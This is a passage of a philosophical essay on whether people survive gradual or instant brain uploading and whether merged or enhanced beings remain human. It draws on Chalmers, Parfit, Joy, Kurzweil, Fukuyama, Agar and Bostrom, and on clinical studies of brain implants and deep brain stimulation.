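Weir thinks that neither view suits people who want to become posthuman to avoid death. If survival consists only of continuities that surgeons can preserve, then by Parfit's reasoning survival matters much less than these people supposed. If survival is a further fact beyond those continuities, as the intuitive view holds, then preserving them does not guarantee it. This dilemma is a problem for Kurzweil, who calls the loss of a person "the ultimate loss" and also says that a person is principally a pattern. It is less of a problem for Chalmers, because he has no settled theory of identity and claims only that Dave survives the operations insofar as people ordinarily survive from year to year.

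### Whether speed could make the difference

Chalmers's main reason for thinking that Dave survives is that Dave's consciousness need never stop. Replacing a neuron, or a small group of neurons, does not interrupt it. If nothing interrupts it, a single stream of consciousness runs through the whole procedure, and Chalmers argues that the original person survives wherever there is a single stream. This argument does not depend on the operations taking 100 months.

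An unbroken stream of consciousness during gradual replacement doesn't prove that the patient survives, because the stream might pass from one person to another, as a baton passes between relay runners. But if that could happen unnoticed during replacement, it could also happen in everyday life, and the patient has no better evidence of having survived an ordinary day. Survival doesn't require an unbroken stream in any case, since people wake up from general anaesthesia as themselves.

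If continuity is what matters, the surgeons can work quickly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which gives the following rates for surgeons who work round the clock:

| Length of the whole procedure | Neurons per second |
|---|---|
| Ten years | about 270 |
| 100 months | about 330 |
| 100 days | about 10,000 |
| 24 hours | about 1 million |
| One hour | about 24 million |
| One minute | about 1.4 billion |

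Even the ten-year course is faster than the word "gradual" suggests. If Chalmers's surgeons did each month's work in a single operation, they would replace about 860 million neurons at a time.

It would be very strange if a person survived having 270 neurons replaced each second but died at 271. Wiley and Koene consider the alternative, that less of the person survives as the pace increases, and find it no better. On that view, a brain produced at one speed would contain, say, 70 per cent of the original person and 30 per cent of a new one, while an identical brain produced faster would contain less of the original. They can't see what it would mean to bring a fraction of a new person into existence.

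The least arbitrary limit on the speed of replacement would come from how fast the brain works. Neurons need at least a few thousandths of a second to affect one another, and a conscious experience presumably takes longer than that to form. Chalmers allows that if a surgeon worked fast enough, the portions replaced at each moment would be so large that the continuity of consciousness became doubtful. In any tenth of a second, the surgeon replaces less than 0.003 per cent of the neurons if the procedure lasts an hour, and 10 per cent if it lasts one second. Continuity therefore seems to become doubtful only when the whole brain is replaced within about a few seconds, and a procedure spread over ten years would preserve it no better than one that took an afternoon.

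Neurons per second is a crude measure. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, and a surgeon could replace all of those before touching the cortex. Wiley and Koene also mention hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. Doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. The loss is sudden and far larger than Dave's 1 per cent a month, which suggests that survival depends more on how much of the brain keeps working than on how slowly the rest is lost.

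Chalmers follows the increase in speed to its limit, where a machine destroys the whole brain and starts its replacement in the same instant:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading.
3. So he survives instant uploading.

If Dave survives a procedure that takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive an instant one. But a limit can lack a property that everything approaching it has, as a circle lacks the corners of a million-sided polygon. In a gradual procedure, however fast, some new parts work alongside old ones before the old ones go, which never happens in an instant procedure. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the half-replaced brains in between may be needed to pass identity from the old system to the new one. He compares this to the ship of Theseus, where it seems natural to say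 that a crew who replace every plank one by one, even within days, still have the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He adds that the question about the ship may be partly verbal, whereas the question of survival seems to go deeper.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives instant replacement. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person dies. He thinks gradual uploading is certainly the safest kind and probably preserves the person. If he had to choose between gradual uploading and continuing in a slow biological body, he would be happy to upload.

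### Wiley and Koene's case for treating the procedures alike

Wiley and Koene's target is anyone who accepts gradual replacement and dismisses scan-and-copy uploading as "just a copy". They argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they think that both do. To make the comparison exact, they stipulate that the scanned brain is rebuilt as a physical network of artificial neurons, the same down to the last atom as the one that gradual replacement would have produced. (They think a simulation on a computer should work as well, but that takes a separate argument.)

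Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement to copying through an imaginary procedure in between. A tiny device settles beside each neuron and learns how it behaves, and when someone flips a master switch, all the devices take over from the neurons at once. If speed makes no difference, this instantaneous replacement preserves a person as well as gradual replacement does. Wiley and Koene then argue that it is also no different from copying, except that the new brain is nearer. Each device sits perhaps 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from its neuron, while a copied brain might be across the room. They ask how a person could survive a move across the first distance but not the second.

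They add that the tiny jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres across the whole brain. This total means very little, since a million people can each take one step without anyone travelling far. But distance alone does seem the wrong kind of thing to determine whether someone lives or dies.

In a 2012 paper that Wiley and Koene quote, Joseph Corabi and Schneider argued that to survive uploading, a person would have to move instantly from the brain to the computer. This motion would be "oddly discontinuous", because nobody could trace the person moving across gradually. Corabi and Schneider treat a person as a thing that has mental properties, and ordinary things pass through the places in between when they move. Wiley and Koene answer that minds have no location, so nothing has to travel. They add that during gradual replacement a neuron's work also jumps to the neighbouring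 device, so a critic who objects to jumps should object to gradual replacement too.

Gradual replacement can meet the demand for a traceable path better than this reply allows. A firm that opens an office across the street, uses both offices for a year and then closes the first has moved along a traceable path. Similarly, a brain could take in an artificial part, work with it for a while and then lose an old part, and the person would be wherever the working brain was. A scanned copy is never part of the old brain, and neither are the devices in the instantaneous procedure, which only monitor their neurons until the switch. Wiley and Koene are therefore right to group instantaneous replacement with copying, but the reason they are right does not apply to gradual replacement.

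Wiley and Koene's remaining argument appeals to simplicity. If two procedures produce identical brains, no measurement of those brains could reveal that only one contained the original person. Wiley and Koene use Occam's razor to reject such an undetectable difference. But examining identical twins need not reveal which was born first, even though one of them was. A hospital's records would show how each brain came to exist, so the difference in history is real and anyone could check it. They can fairly ask why a patient should care so much about this history, and Parfit would say that the patient shouldn't.

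### Souls and leftover neurons

Tyler Bauer, a philosopher writing for Mind Matters in 2025, used Kurzweil's later position to argue against the pattern view. If gradual transfer preserves a person and instant copying doesn't, Bauer reasons, identity can't simply be a pattern, because both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly. Bauer concludes that something else must persist through the change that can't be duplicated, and identifies it as the soul.

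The first half of this is correct, and Kurzweil in effect conceded it when he appealed to continuity. The existence of a soul doesn't follow, since the missing ingredient could be the uninterrupted working of the brain. Bauer could answer that continuity can be duplicated, as Parfit's case of the divided brain shows. That is a fair objection to anyone who hopes continuity will always pick out exactly one survivor. But nothing in Bauer's argument indicates whether a soul would stay with a brain while surgeons turned it into silicon, so he can't say that gradual replacement is any safer than scanning.

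Branching can also arise without anyone dividing a brain because, as Wiley and Koene note, replacement in place need not destroy the biological original. Suppose Dave's surgeons keep every neuron alive as they remove it and reassemble the neurons in a second skull. (Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem for the ship of Theseus by imagining that someone saved the old planks and rebuilt the ship.) After 100 months, one patient has been awake throughout and has only chips in his head. Another wakes up for the first time with all of Dave's original brain. Anyone who thinks people go where their brains go should say the second patient is Dave.

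At this slow pace, the second patient's memories would presumably be a muddle, because some of his neurons were removed from Dave eight years before others. That gives the patient with the chips the better claim to be Dave. If the surgeons finish within an hour, the muddle largely disappears. The second patient then wakes up with Dave's own brain and nearly all of his memories, while the patient with the chips still has the unbroken stream of consciousness.

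## Whether the merged being would still be human

Suppose the patient with the chips really is Dave. His family might accept this and still wonder whether he is human. People use the word "human" in at least four senses, and merger affects each sense differently.

### Four senses of "human"

In biology, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, but most definitions rely on common descent or the ability to interbreed. Someone with a cochlear implant still belongs to the species. Dave probably does too, because the surgeons replaced only his brain, and the rest of him is a living human body that could still father a child. An upload does not belong, because it has no cells, genes or parents.

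An exact physical copy is a harder case. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, an engineer's reply to Joy's essay, Toth-Fejel (2000) thought an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be just as human as a clone or a baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. He also asked on what basis anyone could say that humans are "tied to DNA and wet biochemistry". The question is fair because human tumour cells can grow in a dish for decades with their human DNA, but nobody would think humanity had survived if only those cells were left.

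"Human" can also refer to a shared human nature, which includes a body that gets hungry and tired, emotions such as fear and jealousy, and a life of about a century at most, from childhood to death. Kurzweil wants to change much of this. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposes that robots the size of blood cells could deliver nutrients, leaving the gut for "culinary pleasures". A person who replaced a tenth of their red blood cells with artificial ones could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing. He expected most human intelligence to be nonbiological by the 2030s. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, in The New Republic, quotes his later forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

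One such change can also make another necessary. When asked whether a life of many centuries would be boring, Kurzweil agreed that it would lead to "a deep ennui" if nothing else about human life changed, and he proposed expanding people's minds as well. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would either become tedious or change a person's character so much that they would have little reason to look forward to it. Expanding people's minds to prevent tedium makes Williams's worry about changes in character more pressing.

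In a third sense, calling someone human means that they have the moral standing of a person, with rights that others must respect. Kurzweil was thinking partly of this sense when he said in an online discussion of *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that he expected people to come to regard intelligent machines as human (International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design, *Live Moderated Chat*, 2002). He equated being human with being conscious and with being responsible for one's own choices, but these are three different things. A dog is conscious but not human, and a newborn baby is human but not responsible for its choices.

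Kurzweil also pointed out in the chat that nobody thinks people with cochlear implants or implants for Parkinson's disease are less than fully human. He is right, but they would keep their rights even if an implant changed their personality for the worse, so their moral standing doesn't show that they are otherwise unchanged. If moral standing depends on consciousness and having interests, any merged being that remained conscious would keep it. Toth-Fejel bases human worth on what people are, and thinks valuing "human doings" instead of human beings is a grave mistake. This view protects the worth of people whom machines outperform, but it doesn't settle which merged beings have that worth, especially since he doubts that DNA makes people human.

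Finally, when people call a torturer inhuman, they mean that he lacks something in how he cares about others, not that he belongs to another species or has no right to a fair trial. Being human in this sense involves loving particular people and things, staying loyal to them and grieving when they are gone.

### Joy's precious things

Joy uses the word in more than one of these senses. He is thinking of biology when he worries that his work may help to build "the technology that may replace our species", but he describes the essence of humanity in terms of attachments. Near the end of the essay he recalls a scene in the film *Manhattan* in which Woody Allen's character lists what makes life worth living, including Groucho Marx, Cézanne's apples and pears, and the face of Tracy, whom he loves. Joy writes that everyone has such "precious things", and that in caring for them people find "the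 essence of our humanity".

Joy wrote this to explain why he was still hopeful that people would face the dangers ahead, and he never applied it to merger himself. But it fits an objection he had made to Kurzweil a few paragraphs earlier. The French writer Jacques Attali had described four utopias that people pursue: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. Joy thought that near-immortality through robotics was a technological attempt at eternity, which was perhaps not the most desirable of the four. He was objecting to Kurzweil's goal, so his objection would apply equally to a drug that made people immortal without machines.

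On this account of humanity, the prospects for merger are better than Joy supposed. If what matters is the *capacity* to care, an upload that cared about anything would still have it. Allen's character could enjoy Mozart through artificial ears, although tasting the crabs might be harder. If what matters is caring for *these* people and things, a merged being could keep the capacity and still lose a great deal. A man who leaves his wife and becomes devoted to someone else can still care, but his attachment to his wife is gone. Joy predicted that humanity "may well be lost" through merger without asking what would happen to people's attachments, which his own account makes most important.

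### Kurzweil's definition

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that the main political and philosophical issue of the next century would be "the definition of who we are" (quoted in Lucas, 2005, *Kurzweil's Consciousness*). In *The Singularity Is Near*, he rejected the word "posthuman" and defined being human as being part of a civilisation that tries to extend its boundaries. By that standard, people who merge with machines are doing what humans have always done and remain just as human.

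He supported this by asking whether someone with a bionic heart is still human, and then whether someone is with one neural implant, or two, or ten tiny robots in the brain, or 500 million. He asked whether anyone would seriously draw the line at 650 million. This is the heap paradox again. It shows that the boundary is vague, but there can still be clear cases on either side.

The definition could be a discovery about human beings or a decision about how to use a word. If it is a discovery, it needs evidence that people everywhere try to exceed their limits, and that this matters more than anything else about them. There is some evidence for the first claim, since people have settled almost every climate and built machines to fly. But many societies kept much the same tools and customs for thousands of years, and their members were no less human. It is harder to show that trying to exceed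 limits matters most. Humans are also the only animals that cook their food and write wills, and evidence that a trait is unique to humans doesn't show that it is the one worth keeping.

Kurzweil says that whether people will still be human "depends on how you define human". Some observers, he says, define humans by their limitations, but "I prefer to define us" as the species that seeks to go beyond them and succeeds. His wording suggests that he is choosing a definition. He is entitled to that preference, but it gives no reassurance to a person who fears losing something through merger, because redefining "human" would not prevent the loss.

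The definition also has problems. In the question-and-answer version, humans are a *species*, yet in the book Kurzweil says that species is a biological concept and that merger will take people beyond biology. Defining humans by their civilisation avoids this inconsistency but is too broad. If every person died childless and the robots they had built went on exploring the galaxy, humanity would have survived as long as the robots counted as part of the same civilisation. Joy would have regarded this outcome as the disaster he was warning about.

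Under Kurzweil's definition, a civilisation could lose its humanity by ceasing to expand. Strictly applied, the definition implies that merging with machines could never make people less human, but that Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies might.

Kurzweil is right, though, that people who define humanity by its limits have to explain why dying at eighty is more essential to being human than trying not to die. Most of what Allen's character lists is neither a limit nor an escape from one, so defining humanity by its limits or by escaping them doesn't explain much about it.

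### Fukuyama and Agar on what people would lose

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known case for protecting human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He was writing mainly about drugs and genetic engineering, but his argument also applies to machinery in the brain. Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from its genes. He uses the term "Factor X" for what remains of a person after everything accidental, such as wealth, skin colour and talent, is taken away, and he thinks it is why all people deserve a basic level of respect. Factor X can't be reduced to reason, consciousness, emotion or any other single trait, because it consists of all of them working together. If engineers change one part, they may damage the basis of equal rights without realising it.

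This argument links moral standing to human nature, but the link is weak. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and others lose the ability to speak or reason. They lack some typical human traits but keep all their rights. Fukuyama can reply that they keep them because they belong to a species whose members typically have these traits. But if belonging to the species is enough, a person who changed after birth would still belong, so it isn't clear why they would lose their moral standing by merging.

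Fukuyama made a better argument, about emotions, in a 2004 article for *Foreign Policy*. He argued that people's good qualities are closely connected to their bad ones. Someone who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and someone with no sense of exclusive attachment would not be loyal to those close to them. If he is right, an engineer who removed jealousy from a merged mind could accidentally weaken love. The claim is too strong, since some people seem to love without much jealousy. But human emotions plausibly depend on one another in ways nobody yet understands, which is a good reason to be careful about changing them one at a time.

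The philosopher Nicholas Agar does not rely on a hidden essence. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he distinguishes moderate enhancement, which he accepts, from radical enhancement, which raises people's abilities far beyond anything now possible for human beings. He argues that some experiences have value for members of one species and not for members of another, and that this is no mistake on either side. People have reason to value human friendships, human achievements and the raising of human children. A being with a mind millions of times more powerful might have no reason to value any of these, so a person who became one would be cut off from the things that had made life good. (Agar has a separate argument about the risk that an upload would not be conscious.)

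Agar develops the point in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) with the example of running a marathon. An amateur who finishes in four hours can imagine what it is like for a champion to finish in just over two, because both experience aching legs and shortness of breath. Someone with bionic legs who covered the distance in a few minutes would have done something the amateur couldn't relate to and might not find very interesting. Marathon runners want more than to reach the finish, which they could already do more easily by car.

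Growing up also cuts people off from what they valued, so Agar's argument can't be that losing an old value is always bad. A woman of forty no longer wants to play with the toy trains she loved at six, and no one thinks she should have stayed a child. But she probably still loves the mother who gave her the trains. Growing up usually replaces a person's pleasures much faster than their closest relationships, and radical enhancement might disrupt those relationships too. If she thought millions of times faster than her mother, the gap between two of her mother's words would feel like weeks.

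### A mind native to computers

In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, his chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Thomas Ray, a zoologist who had studied evolution inside computers, gave a different reason to expect a loss. He mainly argued against the idea that engineers could make an intelligent machine by copying a human brain. He compared this to early cinema, when directors filmed stage plays because they had not yet understood what the new medium could do.

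Ray argues that the brain is a chemical organ whose workings depend on its materials, so a metallic copy could never work in exactly the same way. He expects minds that develop in computers to be as different from human minds as computers are from flesh. To show how hard such differences are to foresee, he asks readers to imagine being robots who have never heard of carbon-based life. One robot brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water to a meeting and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The engineers might suggest tiny molecular switches, but none would think of neurons, let alone brains in bodies that have to eat. Ray thinks people are just as badly placed to imagine a natural digital mind. He suggested letting one evolve in a kind of wildlife reserve spread across spare computing time, and thought the result would be "a fundamentally alien intelligence" that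 complemented human abilities instead of duplicating them.

Ray was discussing artificial minds and copied brains, not people who replace their neurons gradually. If he is right that faithful copies are impossible, his argument doesn't apply directly to a successful upload either. But it suggests what might happen to one later. An upload would start with a human mind's habits but have little use for many of them in its new environment. It could move between locations without crossing the space between them, so it wouldn't need to walk. It might be able to duplicate itself when it was busy or share a memory directly with a friend. After a few centuries, an upload that used these powers might become something like Ray's alien, even if the original scan was perfect.

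One of Ray's examples supports a more hopeful view. The day after Princess Diana died, he saw a demonstration of Alpha World, a three-dimensional online world that its users, mostly teenagers, had built. They had filled it with memorials to her, including bouquets beside fountains and photographs with messages. Ray was disappointed that people who could do anything in cyberspace had imitated real memorials. But the software did not make them mourn. They brought an attachment into a new medium and expressed it there, and Joy might have recognised them as human for that reason. However, they still had ordinary brains, which an upload would not.

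### Clark and Bostrom on why merger need not be a loss

The philosopher Andy Clark denies that joining minds to machines departs from human nature. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argues that he is already a cyborg, even though he has no implants. Most people can't multiply two large numbers in their heads, but with pen and paper they can break the problem into small steps and store the results on the page. Clark considers the page part of the system that does the thinking. Human brains are unusually flexible, especially in childhood, and they develop around the tools available to them. A brain that has grown up with writing works differently from one that hasn't. Clark thinks human minds are distinctive because they combine so readily with outside tools.

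This looks like Kurzweil's definition, but Clark supports his with evidence from psychology and neuroscience about how brains adapt to tools. This makes it very hard to argue that technology is inhuman just because it is part of a person's thinking. However, all his examples involve a living brain that learns to use a tool, such as the notebook, and can stop using it. Gradual replacement removes that brain, and an upload never has one. Even if merging with tools comes naturally to people, some mergers may still be bad for them, just as a natural taste for sugar can lead people to eat too much of it.

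Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long defended enhancement, can do so without showing that merged people would still be human. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. A posthuman in this sense could still belong to *Homo sapiens*. A woman who stayed healthy for a thousand years would be posthuman even if she had no machinery in her head.

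Bostrom then describes how the change might feel. A person's health improves, and they have more energy. They follow conversations more easily and hear more in music. At 170 they feel stronger than ever, have close friends who have changed along with them, and are still quick to sympathise with anyone in trouble. Bostrom thinks that at least some lives of this kind would be very good, and that it could be good for people living now to grow into them. Most readers would probably agree about this life, but Bostrom has described someone who kept nearly everything Joy cared about and then gained more. He therefore doesn't answer Agar, who doubts that radical enhancement would leave those things in place.

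Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama is stronger. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) separates two meanings of "dignity": the moral status that everyone has equally, and a worthiness or nobility that people have to different degrees. Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans should lack either, or why their moral status should take away anyone else's. Western societies have gradually extended full status to people they once excluded, and he thinks they could extend it to posthumans too. Critics of enhancement often cite Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, but Bostrom reads it as a warning about the opposite of enhancement, because its rulers stunt people's minds and dull their feelings to keep society stable. That is a reasonable reading of the novel's lower castes, but the citizens also take a drug to get rid of unwelcome feelings, and most of them regard the drug as an improvement.

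Others accept that humanity would end and do not mind. Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would make their own way while their aged parents faded out. Joy was responding to this idea when he denied that the robots would be our children in any sense. Whether the comparison is comforting depends on what the machines inherit. Parents can face death more easily if their children will remember them and look after some of the things they loved. If the machines had no interest in anything people had cared about, people would seem to have little reason to think of them as family.

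*The Singularity Is Near* also suggests that something better can make up for a loss. In a conversation printed in the book, Bill Gates remarks that everything of value is fleeting, and Kurzweil agrees but says that "something of even greater value" replaces it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against this attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Cohen, a socialist, used "conservatism" to mean a reluctance to destroy valuable things even when something slightly better would take their place. Someone who loves a friend, for example, does not want to exchange that friend for a funnier one. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh a loss, but his argument explains why a person might hesitate to merge even after accepting everything Bostrom says about how good posthuman lives would be.

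### Hillis's reply to Joy

Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Joy showed him the passages he found disturbing. Hillis answered at once that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This surprised Joy, but less so once he remembered Hillis's remark in Kurzweil's book that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it."

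As a prediction, this is probably right about many people. Kurzweil similarly predicts that society will reach the Singularity through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope". But in *The Next Big Thing?*, the Los Angeles Times review of his 2005 book, the critic doubts that human adaptation can keep up with exponential change and expects some people to refuse to be transformed for aesthetic or religious reasons. They would have to get used to living among people who had merged, which is a different and perhaps harder adjustment.

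Even if everyone adapted, they could still have lost something. A man whose hearing fades over thirty years may get used to a spring without birdsong and eventually stop thinking about it, but he has still lost something he valued. A man who moves to a noisy street may get used to the traffic without losing anything he cared about. Hillis's answer would be true in both cases, so Joy can't use it to determine which one merger resembles.

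This is no reason to ignore what people report after a change. Healthy people tend to overestimate how miserable they would be with a serious disability, and those who have lived with one are often better judges. Their testimony counts because the disability usually leaves their judgement intact, so they can say what they miss and what turned out not to matter. But merger could alter the part of a person that makes such comparisons. Agar illustrates the problem with Jack Finney's novel *The Body Snatchers*, in which alien replacements assure the remaining humans that life is better after the change. The replacements may be sincere, but their contentment is not a reason to join them.

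Joy could have answered Hillis with two points from the same essay. He blamed people's lack of alarm partly on a "bias toward instant familiarity and unquestioning acceptance", and he wrote that a series of small, sensible advances can add up to something very dangerous. He was thinking of self-replicating machines, but small changes to one person can add up too.

### Forty years of small edits

Imagine a woman called Miriam whose sister has died, leaving two young sons. Miriam had promised her sister she would look after them. She has an implant that lets a clinic adjust the strength of particular feelings. Her grief keeps her awake, and her loyalty to the boys takes up most of her weekends. Each year the clinic offers to reduce both feelings by 5 per cent. Miriam considers the offer carefully, decides so small a change can't do much harm, and agrees.

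| Years of edits | Strength of feeling compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent |
| 20 | 36 per cent |
| 40 | 13 per cent |

Miriam would have been appalled if the clinic had offered at the beginning to remove 87 per cent of her grief and loyalty in an afternoon. Instead, she agreed to forty smaller changes, and each time the person who agreed was the product of the earlier ones. Unlike identity, approval does not carry over from step to step. Miriam at the start approves of what she will be like in a year, and that later Miriam approves of the next change, but it does not follow that Miriam at the start would approve of what she is like at the end.

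The edits also weaken her resistance to further edits. In the first year she hesitated largely because of her love for her sister and her sense of what she owed the boys. By the twentieth year those feelings have about a third of their original strength, so she is less inclined to object. The clinic could probably offer a cut of 10 per cent by then without alarming her.

Grief also fades naturally, and people don't think a widow has lost her humanity when she begins to laugh again. But even natural recovery can be a little disturbing. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller notes that bereaved people often recover sooner than they expected. He finds this partly regrettable, because those who recover quickly may lose sight of how much the dead person mattered. Miriam's edits are more disturbing still. People in ordinary mourning usually go on remembering and talking about the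 person they have lost while the pain lessens, but her implant reduces the pain whether or not she does any of that.

Bostrom would ask why the original strength of her feelings should be the right one. He and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006. Under this test, people who object to changing something in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If they object to that too, they should explain why the present level is best. Hardly anyone would advise Miriam to make her grief 5 per cent worse each year, so perhaps her friends are simply attached to the way things are.

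This is a good challenge in the case of grief. Evolution had no reason to set grief at the level that would be best for Miriam, and a modest reduction that let her sleep might only help her. The challenge can be answered in the case of loyalty, because how strong her loyalty should be depends on something outside her. Her two nephews need her to turn up, and she promised she would. An edit that left her unable to keep that promise would be too large even if it made her feel better.

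After forty years, Miriam is a member of *Homo sapiens* with an implant and still has all her rights. Most of her human nature is intact, since she still eats, ages and enjoys company. Her memory is as good as it was. Whether or not she is strictly the same person, she counts as human by Kurzweil's definition because she has gone beyond a limitation that evolution gave her. By Joy's account, she has lost much of what made her human unless she has come to care for other things as deeply, though even then her nephews have lost her.

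This has little to do with silicon, because a drug could have had the same effect. Not every merged person would make Miriam's choices, either. Some might use the same implant to strengthen a failing loyalty, or ask a friend to veto edits they would once have refused.

The clinic could also keep a record of Miriam's original settings and restore them for a day in the fortieth year, so that she could compare. The restored Miriam would probably be horrified and ask to keep the original settings. If the edited Miriam were told of this, she might answer that anyone in that much pain would say so. Each judges by the feelings she has at the time, and there is no Miriam without settings who could decide between them. But both would remember making the promise, and either could ask her nephews whether she had kept it.

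## What existing brain implants and brain emulations show

Surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of more than 100,000 people, and researchers have asked some of them whether they still feel like themselves. Kurzweil used such devices to argue that humans had already begun merging with machines. All of these devices are added to a living brain, so they can show how people feel and behave with implants and how close engineers are to more drastic procedures.

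### The seizure-warning implant

In the first human trial of a device that predicts epileptic seizures, fifteen Australians whose epilepsy had resisted treatment received electrodes on the surface of the brain. A wire ran down the neck to a transmitter below the collarbone. Software learned each patient's patterns of brain activity, and a hand-held box lit up or beeped to warn of a likely seizure, so that the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen, five in person for about an hour each and one by email.

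Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control of their lives. One of them, Patient 1, could do things like play cricket, but didn't think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

The other two reports are more extreme. Patient 6, one of the four who gained confidence, said the device was "like an alien at first" but in time "it became me", and that with it she had found herself. Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy since she was sixteen by pretending it didn't exist. Her box was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, and she became depressed again.

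Six volunteers are too few to show how common either reaction is, but Patient 6's account is remarkable because her implant sent no signals into her brain. It only recorded activity there, and she learned its predictions by looking and listening. Her account supports Clark's view that people readily treat outside tools as part of themselves. It also means that feeling fused with a machine is poor evidence that the machine has taken over any of one's thinking.

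*Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026), a review of hybrid technologies, repeats a report that some patients wept when they had to give up their implants and said "I lost myself". They had lost something important to them, perhaps their confidence or a way of living. But they were still there to mourn it, so they had not lost themselves in the sense that matters in Kurzweil's story of the sleeping copy.

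### Deep brain stimulation and personality

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep inside the brain, and a battery-powered unit in the chest sends regular electrical pulses through them. This can relieve tremor and stiffness in Parkinson's disease. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients between one and six years after the surgery. Eight said they had at times felt estranged from themselves.

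How patients had felt about their disease seemed to affect whether they felt estranged afterwards. The four who thought Parkinson's had not intruded on their lives did not feel estranged, but eight of the other thirteen did. The reports of the remaining five were too unclear to classify.

Some of the estranged patients felt too strong. Patient 09 felt fifteen years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. The same day a clinician turned up her stimulation, Patient 07 set off on foot to reach her husband, a journey that would have taken days. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", she said. Unlike Joe at the basketball game, she could notice the change, because the stimulation altered how her brain worked but left her able to compare the effects with her usual behavior.

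Patient 04 had the worst experience. She developed mania, attempted suicide and hated the implant. She said she was "not the me that went into the surgery", and that her family grieved for the person she had been. The harm was serious, but it was a change in character. If she had literally become someone else, the woman who went into surgery would be dead, and the patient could not complain that the operation had changed *her*. Even the most alarming interviews therefore concern what someone is like, or how she sees herself, and do not settle the question of personal identity that Joy raised.

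The interviews also do not prove that the electrodes caused the changes. Gilbert and his co-authors say that stimulation alone may not be responsible, since surgery, the disease's progress and changes in medication can all affect personality. Almost 17 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take one common class of drugs develop compulsive habits, such as gambling or shopping, without any implant.

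Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They wrote that the idea that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes a patient's personality or identity had become an "unchallenged narrative" among ethicists, but that few primary studies supported it. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agreed that such claims should match the evidence, but thought the review had weakened the claim without refuting it.

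*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) has the best design so far. Before surgery at the Cleveland Clinic, Parkinson's patients named the three characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour, optimism or friendliness. Each patient and a caregiver, who was a spouse, relative or friend, rated how strongly the patient showed those traits before the operation and six and twelve months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed the study.

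On average the ratings rose, and the patients' companions saw the same trend. The table counts the people whose rating for at least one trait had changed substantially after six months. (Someone could improve on one trait and decline on another.)

| Who gave the ratings | Patients with a substantial rise | Patients with a substantial drop |
|---|---|---|
| The patients themselves | 23 of 49 | 4 of 49 |
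| Their companions | 21 of 49 | 4 of 49 |

The companions' ratings matter because a brain implant might also alter a patient's judgement of what the implant has done. However, Merner and her colleagues did not compare these patients with others who went without surgery, and most of the patients may have been recovering traits that Parkinson's had weakened. Such a recovery is little evidence of how an implant would affect a healthy person who gets one to keep up with machines.

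Other studies found less welcome changes. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), 40 patients took personality tests before surgery and after three months of stimulation. They scored lower on persistence the second time, and their relatives thought they acted with less forethought. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reports that patients and relatives both saw a fall in conscientiousness and a rise in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings. But only 17 of its 32 participants had stimulators, and the other 15 had drug pumps.

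These results conflict with Merner's less than they seem to, because a patient can become both more impulsive and more cheerful. Together, the two sets of results make it likely that stimulation, or the treatment that comes with it, sometimes alters character, but they do not support the idea that it regularly changes patients beyond recognition.

Such changes are even harder to judge in people with psychiatric illnesses. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) describes the experiences of 18 patients who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and discusses the difficulty of defining a personality change in such cases. If a man has checked the locks for three hours a day since he was fifteen, his family may never have known him without the illness, so they can't easily say whether treatment has changed or restored him.

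### A prosthesis for memory

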